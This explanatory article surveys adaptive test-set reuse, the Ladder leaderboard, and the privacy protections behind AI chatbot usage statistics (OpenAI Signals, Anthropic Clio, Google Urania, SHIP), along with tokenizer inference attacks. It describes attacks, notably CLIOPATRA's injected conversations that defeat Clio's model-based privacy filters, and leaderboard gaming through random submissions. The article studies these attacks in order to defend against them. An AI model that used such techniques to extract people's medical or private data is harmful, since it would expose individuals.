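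Thresholdout, a method proposed by Dwork and colleagues, uses noise sparingly. For each question, it compares the model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden test data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the test score with noise added, and it can give only a limited number of such answers. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the analyst from overfitting to the test set, although the reported scores could be off by 4 points. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires.

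The number of questions is still limited. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and others, 2014) shows that a test set of n records can answer on the order of n² adaptive questions if each answer has independent noise, compared with about n if the answers are exact. These rates leave out large factors. For 100 questions with an error of at most 5 points, the paper's formula requires about 177,000 records even if its unspecified constant is only 1. Later proofs reduced the requirement, but the n² rate still doesn't mean that records from 2,000 patients can reliably answer 4 million questions.

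Hardt and Ullman (2014) studied whether a better method could answer more than n² adaptive questions. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, they proved that no method with a feasible running time can accurately answer more than about n³. Their attacker uses the answers to identify one record in the sample, excludes it from later questions and repeats. When only a few unidentified records are left, they are too few to represent the population, so the attacker can easily find a question that gets a wrong answer.

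In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit to about n², which matches what simple noise achieves. They also showed that any feasible method that stays accurate beyond this limit must reveal nearly all the records. Both results assume that standard cryptography is possible and that each record has enough attributes. They also assume a hostile analyst who already knows the population, so honest researchers may be able to ask more questions.

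### The Ladder

A leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use this to avoid the limit on general questions. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 1 percentage point, and then handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate its accuracy on the hidden test set.
2. Compare this with the best score on the leaderboard.
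3. If the new score is higher by more than one step, round it to the nearest step and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

| Submission | Exact accuracy | Needed to beat the leaderboard | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | – | 80% |
| 2 | 80.9% | over 81% | 80% |
| 3 | 81.6% | over 81% | 82% |
| 4 | 82.7% | over 83% | 82% |
| 5 | 83.4% | over 83% | 83% |

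The participant who sent submission 4 doesn't find out that it scored higher than submission 3. With steps of 1 point, the leaderboard can change only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. So there are relatively few possible histories of feedback, and Blum and Hardt prove that the test set is probably representative for every model these histories could lead to. For k submissions and n test records, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On a leaderboard that publishes every score, an attacker can create an error that grows with √(k/n).

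They demonstrate the difference with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. A participant submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. With 2,000 hidden labels and 400 random submissions, the vote would score about 60% but do no better than chance on new patients. In their simulation with 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard became badly misleading, while the Ladder's error stayed small.

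The simulation used a version of the Ladder that sets the step size automatically, by requiring an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference between two submissions. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, the machine-learning competition website. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The original leaderboard had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm but doesn't show that the contest needed it.

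Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a version that tracks the score for each place on the leaderboard instead of each team, so extra accounts bring no advantage.

The Ladder also doesn't protect patients' privacy. It adds no noise, so a single record can determine whether a submission passes the threshold. A developer could make the comparison private with the sparse vector technique, which uses privacy budget only for submissions that pass. At ε = 0.1 for each new best score, noise would, with 95% probability, shift a comparison on 2,000 patients by at most 6.5 points, enough that the leaderboard would miss most real improvements. With 40,000 patients, the shift would be at most about 0.3 points.

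### How much do reused test sets mislead in practice?

In 2014, Dwork and her co-authors cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of overfitting to reused test sets, but later evidence is more reassuring. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. Other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that developers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, though the models that did better on the old test sets mostly did better on the new ones too. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images.

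*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews possible reasons why benchmarks last longer than the theory suggests. One is that tasks with many possible answers are harder to exploit than yes-or-no tasks. Another, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect already using the Ladder.

Scores on small test sets deserve less confidence. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest of abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. If 10,000 unrelated systems each had a true success rate of 30%, the luckiest would score about 48%. Real entries resemble each other, so luck would add less, but it could still decide a close contest. Deliberately tuning a model on the test data can also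 raise its rank. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* cites a 2026 experiment in which one model tuned this way reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body.

The reassuring evidence also comes mainly from leaderboards with one score. Language-model benchmarks often report several scores, and Allouah and Duchi prove that this can remove the Ladder's advantage. A submission that isn't the best overall may be the best on some combination of tasks, which means many more submissions produce new feedback. With k submissions, the test set has to grow with √k again once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k.

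They tested this by attacking four benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Their program sent each question to one of two language models at random, then combined the random assignments that did well using a majority vote. One version of the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. The other showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. The gap in the table is the 90th percentile of the largest difference between the best overall scores on reused and fresh questions. A false winner ranked first on the reused questions but not on the fresh ones.

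| Benchmark | Gap, overall records only | Gap, task scores | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

The attacks used 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for the others, far more than an honest team would make. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

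Returning a separate score for each patient group after every test uses up the privacy budget faster and gives developers more chances to choose a model that scored well by luck. *DPImageBench* (2025) warns that picking a privately trained model by its exact score on sensitive records may also break the privacy guarantee. A developer could use public or invented records during development, then test the final model once on private patient records and publish the noisy results for each group.

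## How have AI companies protected the statistics they release?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken different approaches to protecting statistics about what people ask chatbots. OpenAI sorts messages into categories and adds noise to the counts. Anthropic publishes written descriptions of groups of conversations and relies on filters and reviews instead of noise. Google's researchers have designed systems that produce similar results with a formal privacy guarantee.

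### OpenAI's Signals

The Signals data show what share of ChatGPT messages are about topics such as writing or technical help, and how this varies by age group, country and type of account. The first version, from February 2026, uses 100,000 messages from each month between July 2024 and December 2025. A language model sorts the messages into categories, so no researcher has to read them.

The sample leaves out business accounts and users under 18. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, it also leaves out deleted conversations and everyone who opted out of sharing messages for model training. Opting out therefore protects people better than any noise could. It may also bias the figures, since people who opt out could use ChatGPT for more sensitive matters.

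In its documentation for version 1.0, OpenAI promises an ε of 2 for each message and a δ of 1/N, where N is a number of messages sent in the period. It doesn't explain why it chose 2. It works out the noise in four steps:

1. *Count the tables that one message can affect.* There are 24 tables, and a message falls into at most one cell of each. Some tables cover only India and others only the United States, so OpenAI puts the maximum at 21. (Its own list suggests 20, so it adds slightly more noise than it needs to.)
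2. *Allow for weights.* OpenAI weights messages to correct for changes in how its logs sample them from day to day. No weight exceeds 1.5, so the sensitivity of all the tables together is √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87.
3. *Adjust for sampling.* OpenAI replaces ε and δ with larger values, which permit less noise.
4. *Find the noise.* OpenAI uses Gaussian noise, which suits overlapping tables, and the exact condition that Balle and Wang derived.

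OpenAI then converts the noisy counts into shares and rounds them to three decimal places.

The sampling adjustment has by far the largest effect. If OpenAI draws a fraction s of all messages, it uses

ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s) and δ′ = δ/s.

As long as OpenAI keeps secret which messages it sampled, outsiders can't be sure whether it counted Ana's, so a weak privacy guarantee for the sample becomes a much stronger one for her. Jorgensen and colleagues use this effect to give each person their own ε.

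### How large is the noise?

The documentation describes the method but doesn't state how much noise it adds. We can estimate the amount by assuming that people send about 75 billion messages a month, that OpenAI draws from all of them, and that N is the monthly total. The first assumption is based on the figure of 2.5 billion messages a day in Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*. Under these assumptions, OpenAI draws one message in 750,000, which gives an ε′ of 15.4 and a δ′ of 1 in 100,000. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 2.4 messages.

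The monthly total makes little difference to the noise. If only 25 billion messages were eligible, the standard deviation would be about 2.6. The meaning of N is less certain, because OpenAI defines it as messages sent "by users in our sample". If those users are only the people whose messages OpenAI drew, N is far smaller, δ is larger and the noise could be even weaker.

The table compares the noise with other errors in the worldwide share of a topic that accounts for 10% of messages. The last row is an invented example, but language models do mislabel messages.

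| Source of error | Size, out of 100,000 messages |
|---|---|
| Privacy noise | 2.4 (standard deviation) |
| Rounding to three decimal places | up to 50 |
| Sampling | 95 (standard deviation) |
| A classifier that wrongly adds 1% of all messages to the topic | 1,000 |

So privacy noise has almost no effect on the worldwide figures, but it matters more for small groups. Suppose the sample contains 200 messages from one US state, and 20% of them are about writing. The sampling error in that share has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, and the privacy noise has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Comparisons between small states need to account for both.

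### What an ε of 2 covers

The promised ε holds only for someone who doesn't know which messages OpenAI drew. For someone who does, the limit is the ε′ of 15.4, which allows the odds to change by a factor of nearly 5 million. This limit exaggerates the risk, because the odds rarely change that much with Gaussian noise. But in the worst case, an attacker who knew every other message in the sample, and started from even odds that Ana's was there too, could guess correctly whether it was about 92% of the time.

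Someone who stole the sample with its labels wouldn't need the published tables. A partial leak is more of a concern, such as a list of the drawn messages without their labels, or a random-number generator whose output an attacker could predict. The standard formula for the noise applies if OpenAI draws each message independently. If it always draws exactly 100,000 messages, including Ana's means leaving out another, and the noise should be about 40% larger.

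The classifier also uses up to ten earlier messages in the conversation as context, so Ana's message can change the label of a later one even if OpenAI never samples hers. Because the sensitivity of 6.87 covers only the cells that contain her own message, the true ε for one message is probably somewhat higher than 2.

The more important limit is that the guarantee covers each message separately rather than everything a person sends. Someone who sends 20 messages a day sends about 600 a month, and multiplying the ε for one message by 600 gives a total of 1,200, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy. The risk is far smaller than that total suggests, because OpenAI has only a 0.08% chance of drawing any of the 600. But sampling doesn't protect the people whose messages are drawn, and OpenAI draws 100,000 messages every month.

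OpenAI could protect each person's data as a whole, with almost no loss of accuracy in its worldwide figures, by keeping at most one message per person and adding more noise. The table compares the current noise with noise that has a standard deviation of 22 messages. In every case, δ is at most 1 in 100,000.

| | Noise of 2.4 messages | Noise of 22 messages |
|---|---|---|
| ε for one message, if the attacker knows which messages OpenAI drew | 15.4 | 2 |
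| ε for a person who sent 600 messages, if the sample is secret and includes at most one | 8.3 | 0.005 |
| Combined error in a worldwide share of 10% | 95 messages | 97 messages |
| Noise in a share of 20% within a group of 200 | 1.1 points | 10 points |

With the larger noise, even a heavy user would have almost complete protection, and the guarantee would no longer depend on keeping the sample secret. It would also cover the context problem, because the earlier messages come from the same person. In small groups, however, the noise would hide most real differences. OpenAI could merge small states or give their tables a larger share of the privacy budget. Asking readers how much error they can tolerate would help here, since a reader who accepts a sampling error of 95 messages has little reason to insist on noise of 2.4.

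### What happens when OpenAI publishes the same months again?

OpenAI updates Signals regularly. It published new figures in May 2026, in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), and again in August and October. The October edition, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers July 2024 to September 2026, including months already in the first version.

Reusing the old noisy counts for those months would cause no further privacy loss. If each edition used fresh noise, four editions at ε = 2 would bring the total ε for a message from July 2024 to 8, enough to take an attacker from even odds to 99.97% certainty. A reader could also average the four editions, which would halve the noise if the sample stayed the same. Drawing a new sample each time would prevent that, but would expose messages from more people. The documentation for version 1.0 doesn't cover repeated releases.

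Later editions also contain more tables. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) introduced statistics for individual countries, including the share of messages about images and other media in 126 of them. If one message could appear in 30 tables instead of 21, the sensitivity would rise to 8.2 and the noise should grow by about 20%. If OpenAI instead gave the new tables a separate ε of 2, the combined ε would be 4.

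The web page for the current version, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), refers readers to a data dictionary for the methods. The settings of version 1.0 may no longer apply, so anyone relying on an ε of 2 should check the dictionary for their edition.

Some Signals figures come from samples of users rather than messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) charts how habits change after people sign up, using a random 0.1% of the users who joined in a period of about six months. Because the chart draws on each user's activity over weeks or months, a guarantee that covers only single messages would give these users little protection. The article describes the data as aggregated but gives no ε, and a total over many thousands of users may well be safe without one.

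### Anthropic's Clio

OpenAI's method requires a fixed list of categories. Anthropic wanted to find uses of its chatbot Claude that nobody had thought to list, so it built a system called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done.
2. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
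3. A language model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. The system arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow tasks.

Clio protects privacy at four points. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information. The system then discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A model describes the remaining clusters under the same instructions. Finally, a model reads every description and removes any cluster that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include facts about a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

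Because Clio requires a minimum number of accounts per cluster, a person with hundreds of conversations can't form a cluster alone. This is an advantage over a guarantee that covers only single messages. But Clio has no ε, and Tamkin and colleagues rely on tests instead because, they write, formal guarantees are difficult to apply to rich textual descriptions. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters. In a separate test of accuracy, Clio put 94% of nearly 20,000 artificial conversations into the right broad category.

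An audit like this shows that the filters work on ordinary conversations. It can't rule out rare failures, and the results may change whenever Anthropic replaces one of the models. It is also weak evidence that the filters would stop someone trying to defeat them, because it only tests conversations that happened to be in the data.

### The August 2026 pilot

Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a note on the web page for Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). The same month, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had let outside researchers use the system. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations it studied involved tasks that affect others or are hard to undo.

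The researchers did not see any Claude conversations. They wrote questions, tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and sent the final versions to Anthropic. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the questions, and its staff read every cluster description before sharing the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that staff edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. They withheld descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards but shared most other evidence of misuse.

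Anthropic also tested for leaks by giving the finished clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. It didn't have anyone check the raw data, because that would have undermined the privacy it was trying to protect. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. They couldn't identify any users or find a violation of Anthropic's written privacy standard. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

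The standard is demanding in that it assumes an attacker knows how the system works, can use any public source and has access to the most capable AI models. It covers facts about small groups and companies as well as individuals. But it permits some disclosures that differential privacy would not. In Anthropic's example, 70% of users in a cluster of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% medium. The system hides the high-frustration category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains exactly one user. Anthropic treats this as harmful only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person.

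Noise could hide that one user with little loss of accuracy. Many of the researchers' questions had a fixed set of possible answers, so the results were simple counts. At ε = 0.1 per question, Laplace noise would change a count by no more than 30 conversations 95% of the time, which is about 0.01 percentage points in a study of 250,000. Twenty such questions would bring the total ε for each conversation to 2. The loss of accuracy would be serious only within small clusters, such as the one with 100 conversations, where exact counts reveal the most. The written descriptions are much harder to protect this way.

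As with Signals, the language model's mistakes can be larger than any reasonable amount of noise. If Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. The privacy protection made such errors harder to find because nobody could check the answers against the conversations.

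### Can someone defeat the filters on purpose?

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) presented an attack on this kind of system in *CLIOPATRA*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They ran their own copy of Clio on a mixture of real public conversations and artificial medical ones. An attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom could extract the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and when the attack produced an answer, it was nearly always right. The attack succeeded less often on larger datasets. Clio's final automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

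The attack requires someone to add their own conversations to the data, and Annamalai and colleagues disagree with Anthropic about how realistic that is. When they reported the problem, Anthropic questioned whether the attack was feasible but acknowledged the overall risk. It was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access. In its appendix, Anthropic argues that outsiders don't know a study's dates or questions in advance, that their conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a huge volume of traffic, and that staff review the results.

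Random sampling is probably the best of these defences, because any given study is unlikely to include the conversation an attacker wants. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot gives more people advance knowledge of a study, including the outside researchers and their acquaintances. They also argue that the Imperial College audit doesn't settle the question, which seems right because the auditors received finished clusters and couldn't influence them. However, nobody has shown that the attack works against Anthropic's live system, and the medical conversations were artificial.

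Differential privacy would settle much of this dispute, because its guarantee holds for every possible dataset, including one that an attacker has partly written. An attacker who adds conversations can't raise the ε for Ana's. Kairouz, who helped design the attack, has also worked on a system that offers this guarantee.

### Google's Urania

That system is Urania, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, designed at Google as a private counterpart to Clio. Its main idea is that the model that writes the descriptions never sees a conversation. It sees only a list of keywords, which the system chooses with noise:

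1. Software converts each conversation into numbers that represent its meaning, as in Clio.
2. A differentially private method finds the centres of the clusters, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest one. This uses a privacy budget of ε_c.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small, at a cost of ε_size.
4. A language model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the cluster, from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent ones, at a cost of ε_hist.
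5. A language model writes a description based on those keywords alone.

The last step adds no privacy loss because it uses only protected results. Even if someone tricks the model then, it has no conversations to reveal. The total ε is ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist, plus any ε used to create the list of keywords. Privacy losses in steps 3 and 4 don't add up across clusters, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster.

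Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used an ε of 1 for cluster sizes and another 1 for the keyword list, and varied the remaining ε. The last column shows how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's descriptions.

| Setting | ε for clusters | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
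| No noise | – | – | – | 91% |
| "Very low privacy" | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| "Low privacy" | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| "Medium privacy" | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| "High privacy" | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting allows an attacker to go from 50% to 99.3% certainty about a single conversation, and at that setting the descriptions miss nearly all the topics. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the clustering step. With more noise, many cluster centres land far from any real conversation, and the number of clusters falls from about 3,700 to 300. They couldn't tell which topics disappeared, but suspect that some kinds of conversation drop out systematically.

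The keyword step has trouble with small clusters too. Each conversation can affect five keyword counts, so an ε of 1 requires Laplace noise with a scale of 5. Among 200 keywords that nobody used, the highest noisy count would typically be about 25. A genuine keyword needs to appear in more than about 25 conversations to stand out reliably, and the simplified Clio's clusters averaged only about 150 conversations.

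Other measures of quality look better but are less convincing. A language model comparing the two systems' descriptions chose Urania's 62–70% of the time, perhaps because common keywords make for concise summaries. But this doesn't show that the descriptions are useful, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored their descriptions separately.

Google also tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the version without differential privacy, where 0.5 is random guessing. Urania's score was lower, as expected, but the attack barely worked on the unprotected version either. A stronger attack, such as Cliopatra, would better test how much the noise helps.

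Knop and Liu describe ε as a limit on the influence of any single user, but the proof covers only a single conversation. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem. Ana has ten conversations in the data, so her total ε at the strictest setting could be as high as 50.

### Secure hardware

Noise limits what readers can learn from a published statistic, but someone still has to process the conversations. In 2025, Albert Cheu and colleagues at Google presented a system that processes them in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer designed to stop even its operator from reading the data. According to *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a language model inside the environment sorts records into categories, and the system releases differentially private totals.

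The hardware protects data only during the calculation, as does the cryptography that lets hospitals calculate a joint AUC, so the published totals still need noise. Combining the hardware with noise could also suit OpenAI, whose ε of 2 depends on keeping its sample secret. If OpenAI drew the sample inside such hardware, fewer people could find out which messages it included.

The system can find categories in the data instead of starting from a fixed list. It has to ignore categories with too few records, because the appearance of a rare category could reveal that someone's conversation was in the data. According to Chen and colleagues, it therefore misses uncommon subjects. They also say it doesn't directly show how two characteristics are related, such as which medical tests doctors suggest for which symptoms.

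### Starting from the questions

SHIP, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, tries to fix both problems by asking analysts for their questions first. A language model identifies the characteristics needed to answer them, such as symptoms and tests. For each characteristic, SHIP builds a hierarchy of categories, from broad to narrow. It adds noise when it looks for common categories in the data, and asks a language model to suggest others that the noise may have hidden. It then generates an artificial table of conversations, with roughly the same patterns as the real ones, that analysts can query freely.

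Chen and colleagues tested several methods on questions with definite answers, such as which of two topics was more common. The table shows the share of correct answers for WildChat.

| ε | Urania | Categories fixed in advance | Categories found in the data, one level | SHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 35% | 45% | 63% |
| 5 | 7% | 39% | 46% | 53% |
| 10 | 7% | 39% | 45% | 59% |

The third method is based on the approach of Cheu and colleagues. SHIP did best at every ε. Its lead was larger on 10,000 artificial conversations, where it got 67–72% correct and no other method got more than 32%. On WildChat, SHIP was most accurate at ε = 1, where the noise was strongest, which suggests that the choice of categories caused more of its errors than the noise did.

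The comparison favours SHIP in two ways. Urania is meant for exploring data without specific questions, so its low scores show mainly that keyword summaries are unsuited to this task. The researchers also calculated the correct answers using categories with three levels, as SHIP does. They acknowledge that this may have helped SHIP but haven't measured by how much.

Even at ε = 10, SHIP also failed to identify the sequences of topics people went through in a conversation reliably. It found mostly short sequences because each long one occurred too rarely to be detected after noise was added, even though the individual topics were common.

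SHIP is given the questions, so it can avoid using its privacy budget on details that nobody needs, but it doesn't account for how accurate each answer has to be. It divides the budget for finding categories equally among all the characteristics and levels. With four characteristics and three levels, each of the 12 parts has about 3.5 times as much noise as it would with the whole budget. An analyst who needs precise figures on symptoms and only a rough idea of the rest gets the same noise for everything. Error limits for each question would let the publisher divide the budget less evenly, as it can for a list of counts.

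## What does the guarantee leave unprotected in a training corpus?

OpenAI knows which account sent each ChatGPT message, so it could extend its Signals guarantee from single messages to whole accounts. A developer who scrapes the web has no similar record linking text to people. Suppose a local newspaper reports that Ana is raising money for the clinic that treats her illness, and names her brother and her doctor. Two other sites copy the article, and a neighbour discusses it on a forum without naming Ana.

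Differential privacy compares a dataset with and without one unit of data, but it is unclear what the developer should remove to get the dataset without Ana. Deleting the article would also delete facts about her brother and her doctor, while the copies and the forum post would still describe her illness.

### Why does scraped text have no clear unit?

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (NIST SP 800-226), by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), is the US standards agency's guidance. In the 2023 draft, Near and Darais write that the unit of privacy is in many ways more important than ε, and they recommend protecting everything one person contributed by default.

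They imagine a café that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. Suppose the café publishes the total with a guarantee that protects each sale individually, which NIST calls *event-level privacy*. At ε = 0.1, the published total would be within 30 of the true total 95% of the time. An attacker who knows about the other 22 sales could subtract them and see that the customer bought far more than 200 lattes. The guarantee would only make it hard to tell whether the customer bought 610 lattes or 611.

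The café could fix this by counting customers. But Near and Darais point out that when one person writes an email about another, it is unclear whose privacy a release would violate. They warn that defining a unit for text, photos and video can be difficult or even impossible.

According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), most papers on generating private synthetic text don't state their unit of privacy, which suggests that they protect single training examples. Protecting each user is better but can still fail if many people give a chatbot the same secret document. If 50 employees paste in a confidential memo, an ε of 0.1 for each employee guarantees only an ε of 5 for the memo.

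*From One Query to Many* (2026) surveys systems that let a language model search private documents, and finds that they all protect documents rather than people. To protect patients, a hospital could merge each patient's records into one document, but the model would then retrieve the whole file instead of the relevant note. The hospital would also need to know which records belong to which patient. Merging doesn't work for an encyclopedia, which has no contributors to count in this way.

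*PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) proposes turning the text into a database first. If every patient has an entry, software can calculate how much one entry affects the answer to a question such as how many patients got worse on a new HIV drug. This seems promising for a hospital with a list of its patients. To do this for web text, the developer would have to identify everyone a page mentions, including people like Ana in the forum post, and compiling that database would itself be a serious intrusion.

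### How much do copies weaken ε?

Even a developer who settles for protecting documents has to deal with copies. Suppose a corpus contains k copies of a document, and D₁, D₂ and so on are the datasets left after deleting one copy, two copies and so on. Each deletion can change a result's probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so with δ at zero,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × P[M(Dₖ) ∈ S].

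The guarantee for all k copies together is therefore kε. A document copied 30 times has an ε of 3 if each copy has an ε of 0.1. The table shows the effect on a count of documents with Laplace noise. The attacker knows all the other documents and starts from even odds that the copied one is in the corpus.

| Copies, each at ε = 0.1 | Total ε | Highest certainty | How often the attacker's best guess is right |
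|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 62% | 61% |
| 30 | 3 | 95% | 89% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.7% |

If δ is above zero, it grows even faster than ε. The group's δ is

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1),

which for 30 copies at ε = 0.1 is about 180 times the original δ.

Contribution limits solve this problem when the developer knows which records belong together. For exact copies, the developer can count each distinct text once. Near-copies are harder to handle. Suppose software groups documents that are connected by a chain of similar pairs, and keeps one document per group. Ten versions of an article might each resemble an eleventh but not each other. The software then keeps one document if the eleventh is in the corpus and ten if it isn't. Because a single document can change the count by 9, the developer can't assume a sensitivity of 1 after removing near-copies.

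### How common are copies?

Recent measurements vary enormously by source.

| Corpus | Share of documents removed as copies or near-copies |
|---|---|
| Web pages for the Olmo 3 language models | 75% |
| Academic PDFs for Olmo 3 | 2.3% |
| Armenian web text, largely news | 22.4% |
| Russian text from the same crawler | 0.9% |
| Scanned Polish texts from before 1918 | 0.14% |

*Olmo 3* (2025) started with 38.7 billion web documents that had passed basic quality filters. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, so each distinct text had appeared three times on average. Removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and removing long repeated passages cut the remaining text by 14%. Some pages appear once and others hundreds of times, so we can infer little about Ana from the average.

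*From Zero to Hero* (2026) attributes the high Armenian figure to the country's news sites, since the same method found few copies in Russian text. In the Polish corpus, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) found few duplicate documents but many overlaps. After its developers removed the duplicates, about 6% of sampled documents still had at least half their text elsewhere in the corpus. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists quotations, copied code and website menus among the passages that comparing whole documents can miss.

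Developers may also put copies back after removing them. Olmo 3's developers removed repetition so that they could later repeat high-quality documents deliberately, and *K2-V2* (2025) gives the same reason for removing near-copies. The same page could therefore be one unit before this deliberate repetition and several after it, so anyone publishing a count needs to specify which version of the corpus it describes.

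### What does a tokenizer reveal?

Adding noise to a count does not protect information that can be recovered from other products of the same text. One product that is easy to overlook is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens for a language model. Many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers, who pay by the token, can check their bills.

Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in the training text into a new token. For example, "t" and "h" might become "th", and later "th" and "e" might become "the". The ordered list of merges is an exact statistic, because each entry records which pair was most frequent at that step. Removing one document can change the order, so the list has no finite ε.

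Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked backwards from such lists to the mix of languages and code. An invented example shows how. Suppose "th" occurs 30 times per thousand pairs in English and 5 times in code, while a semicolon followed by a new line occurs 20 times in code and never in English. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, the share of code, a, must satisfy

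20a ≥ 30(1 − a) + 5a,

so code made up at least two thirds of the text. Each merge gives many such inequalities, one for every pair that it beat. Hayase and colleagues use samples of each type of text to estimate the frequencies, then find the shares that violate the inequalities least.

In tests with known mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. For five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.4 points. They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers:

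| Tokenizer | Estimated content of its training text |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code |
| GPT-4o | 39% languages other than English |
| Mistral Nemo | 47% languages other than English |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code |

These estimates may not describe the models' own training data. Meta reported that books supplied 4.5% of the training data for its first Llama model, but Hayase and colleagues estimate that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's training data, and suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix. The method also becomes less accurate if the samples differ from the text the tokenizer was trained on. When the researchers used Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.01 to 1.7 points.

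### Can outsiders tell which websites a developer used?

The shares of different languages and code in a training corpus reveal a company's choices rather than anyone's private life. But Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* that OpenAI's tokenizers contain the token "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's name. They showed that such rare tokens can reveal whether a developer used a particular dataset.

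Strings that only just became tokens can indicate whether the developer used a particular source. Suppose a string must occur 1,000 times to enter the vocabulary. If it occurs 40 times on one blog and 980 times elsewhere in the data, it becomes a token only if the developer used the blog. A common word would become a token either way, so finding it in the vocabulary doesn't help determine whether the blog was included.

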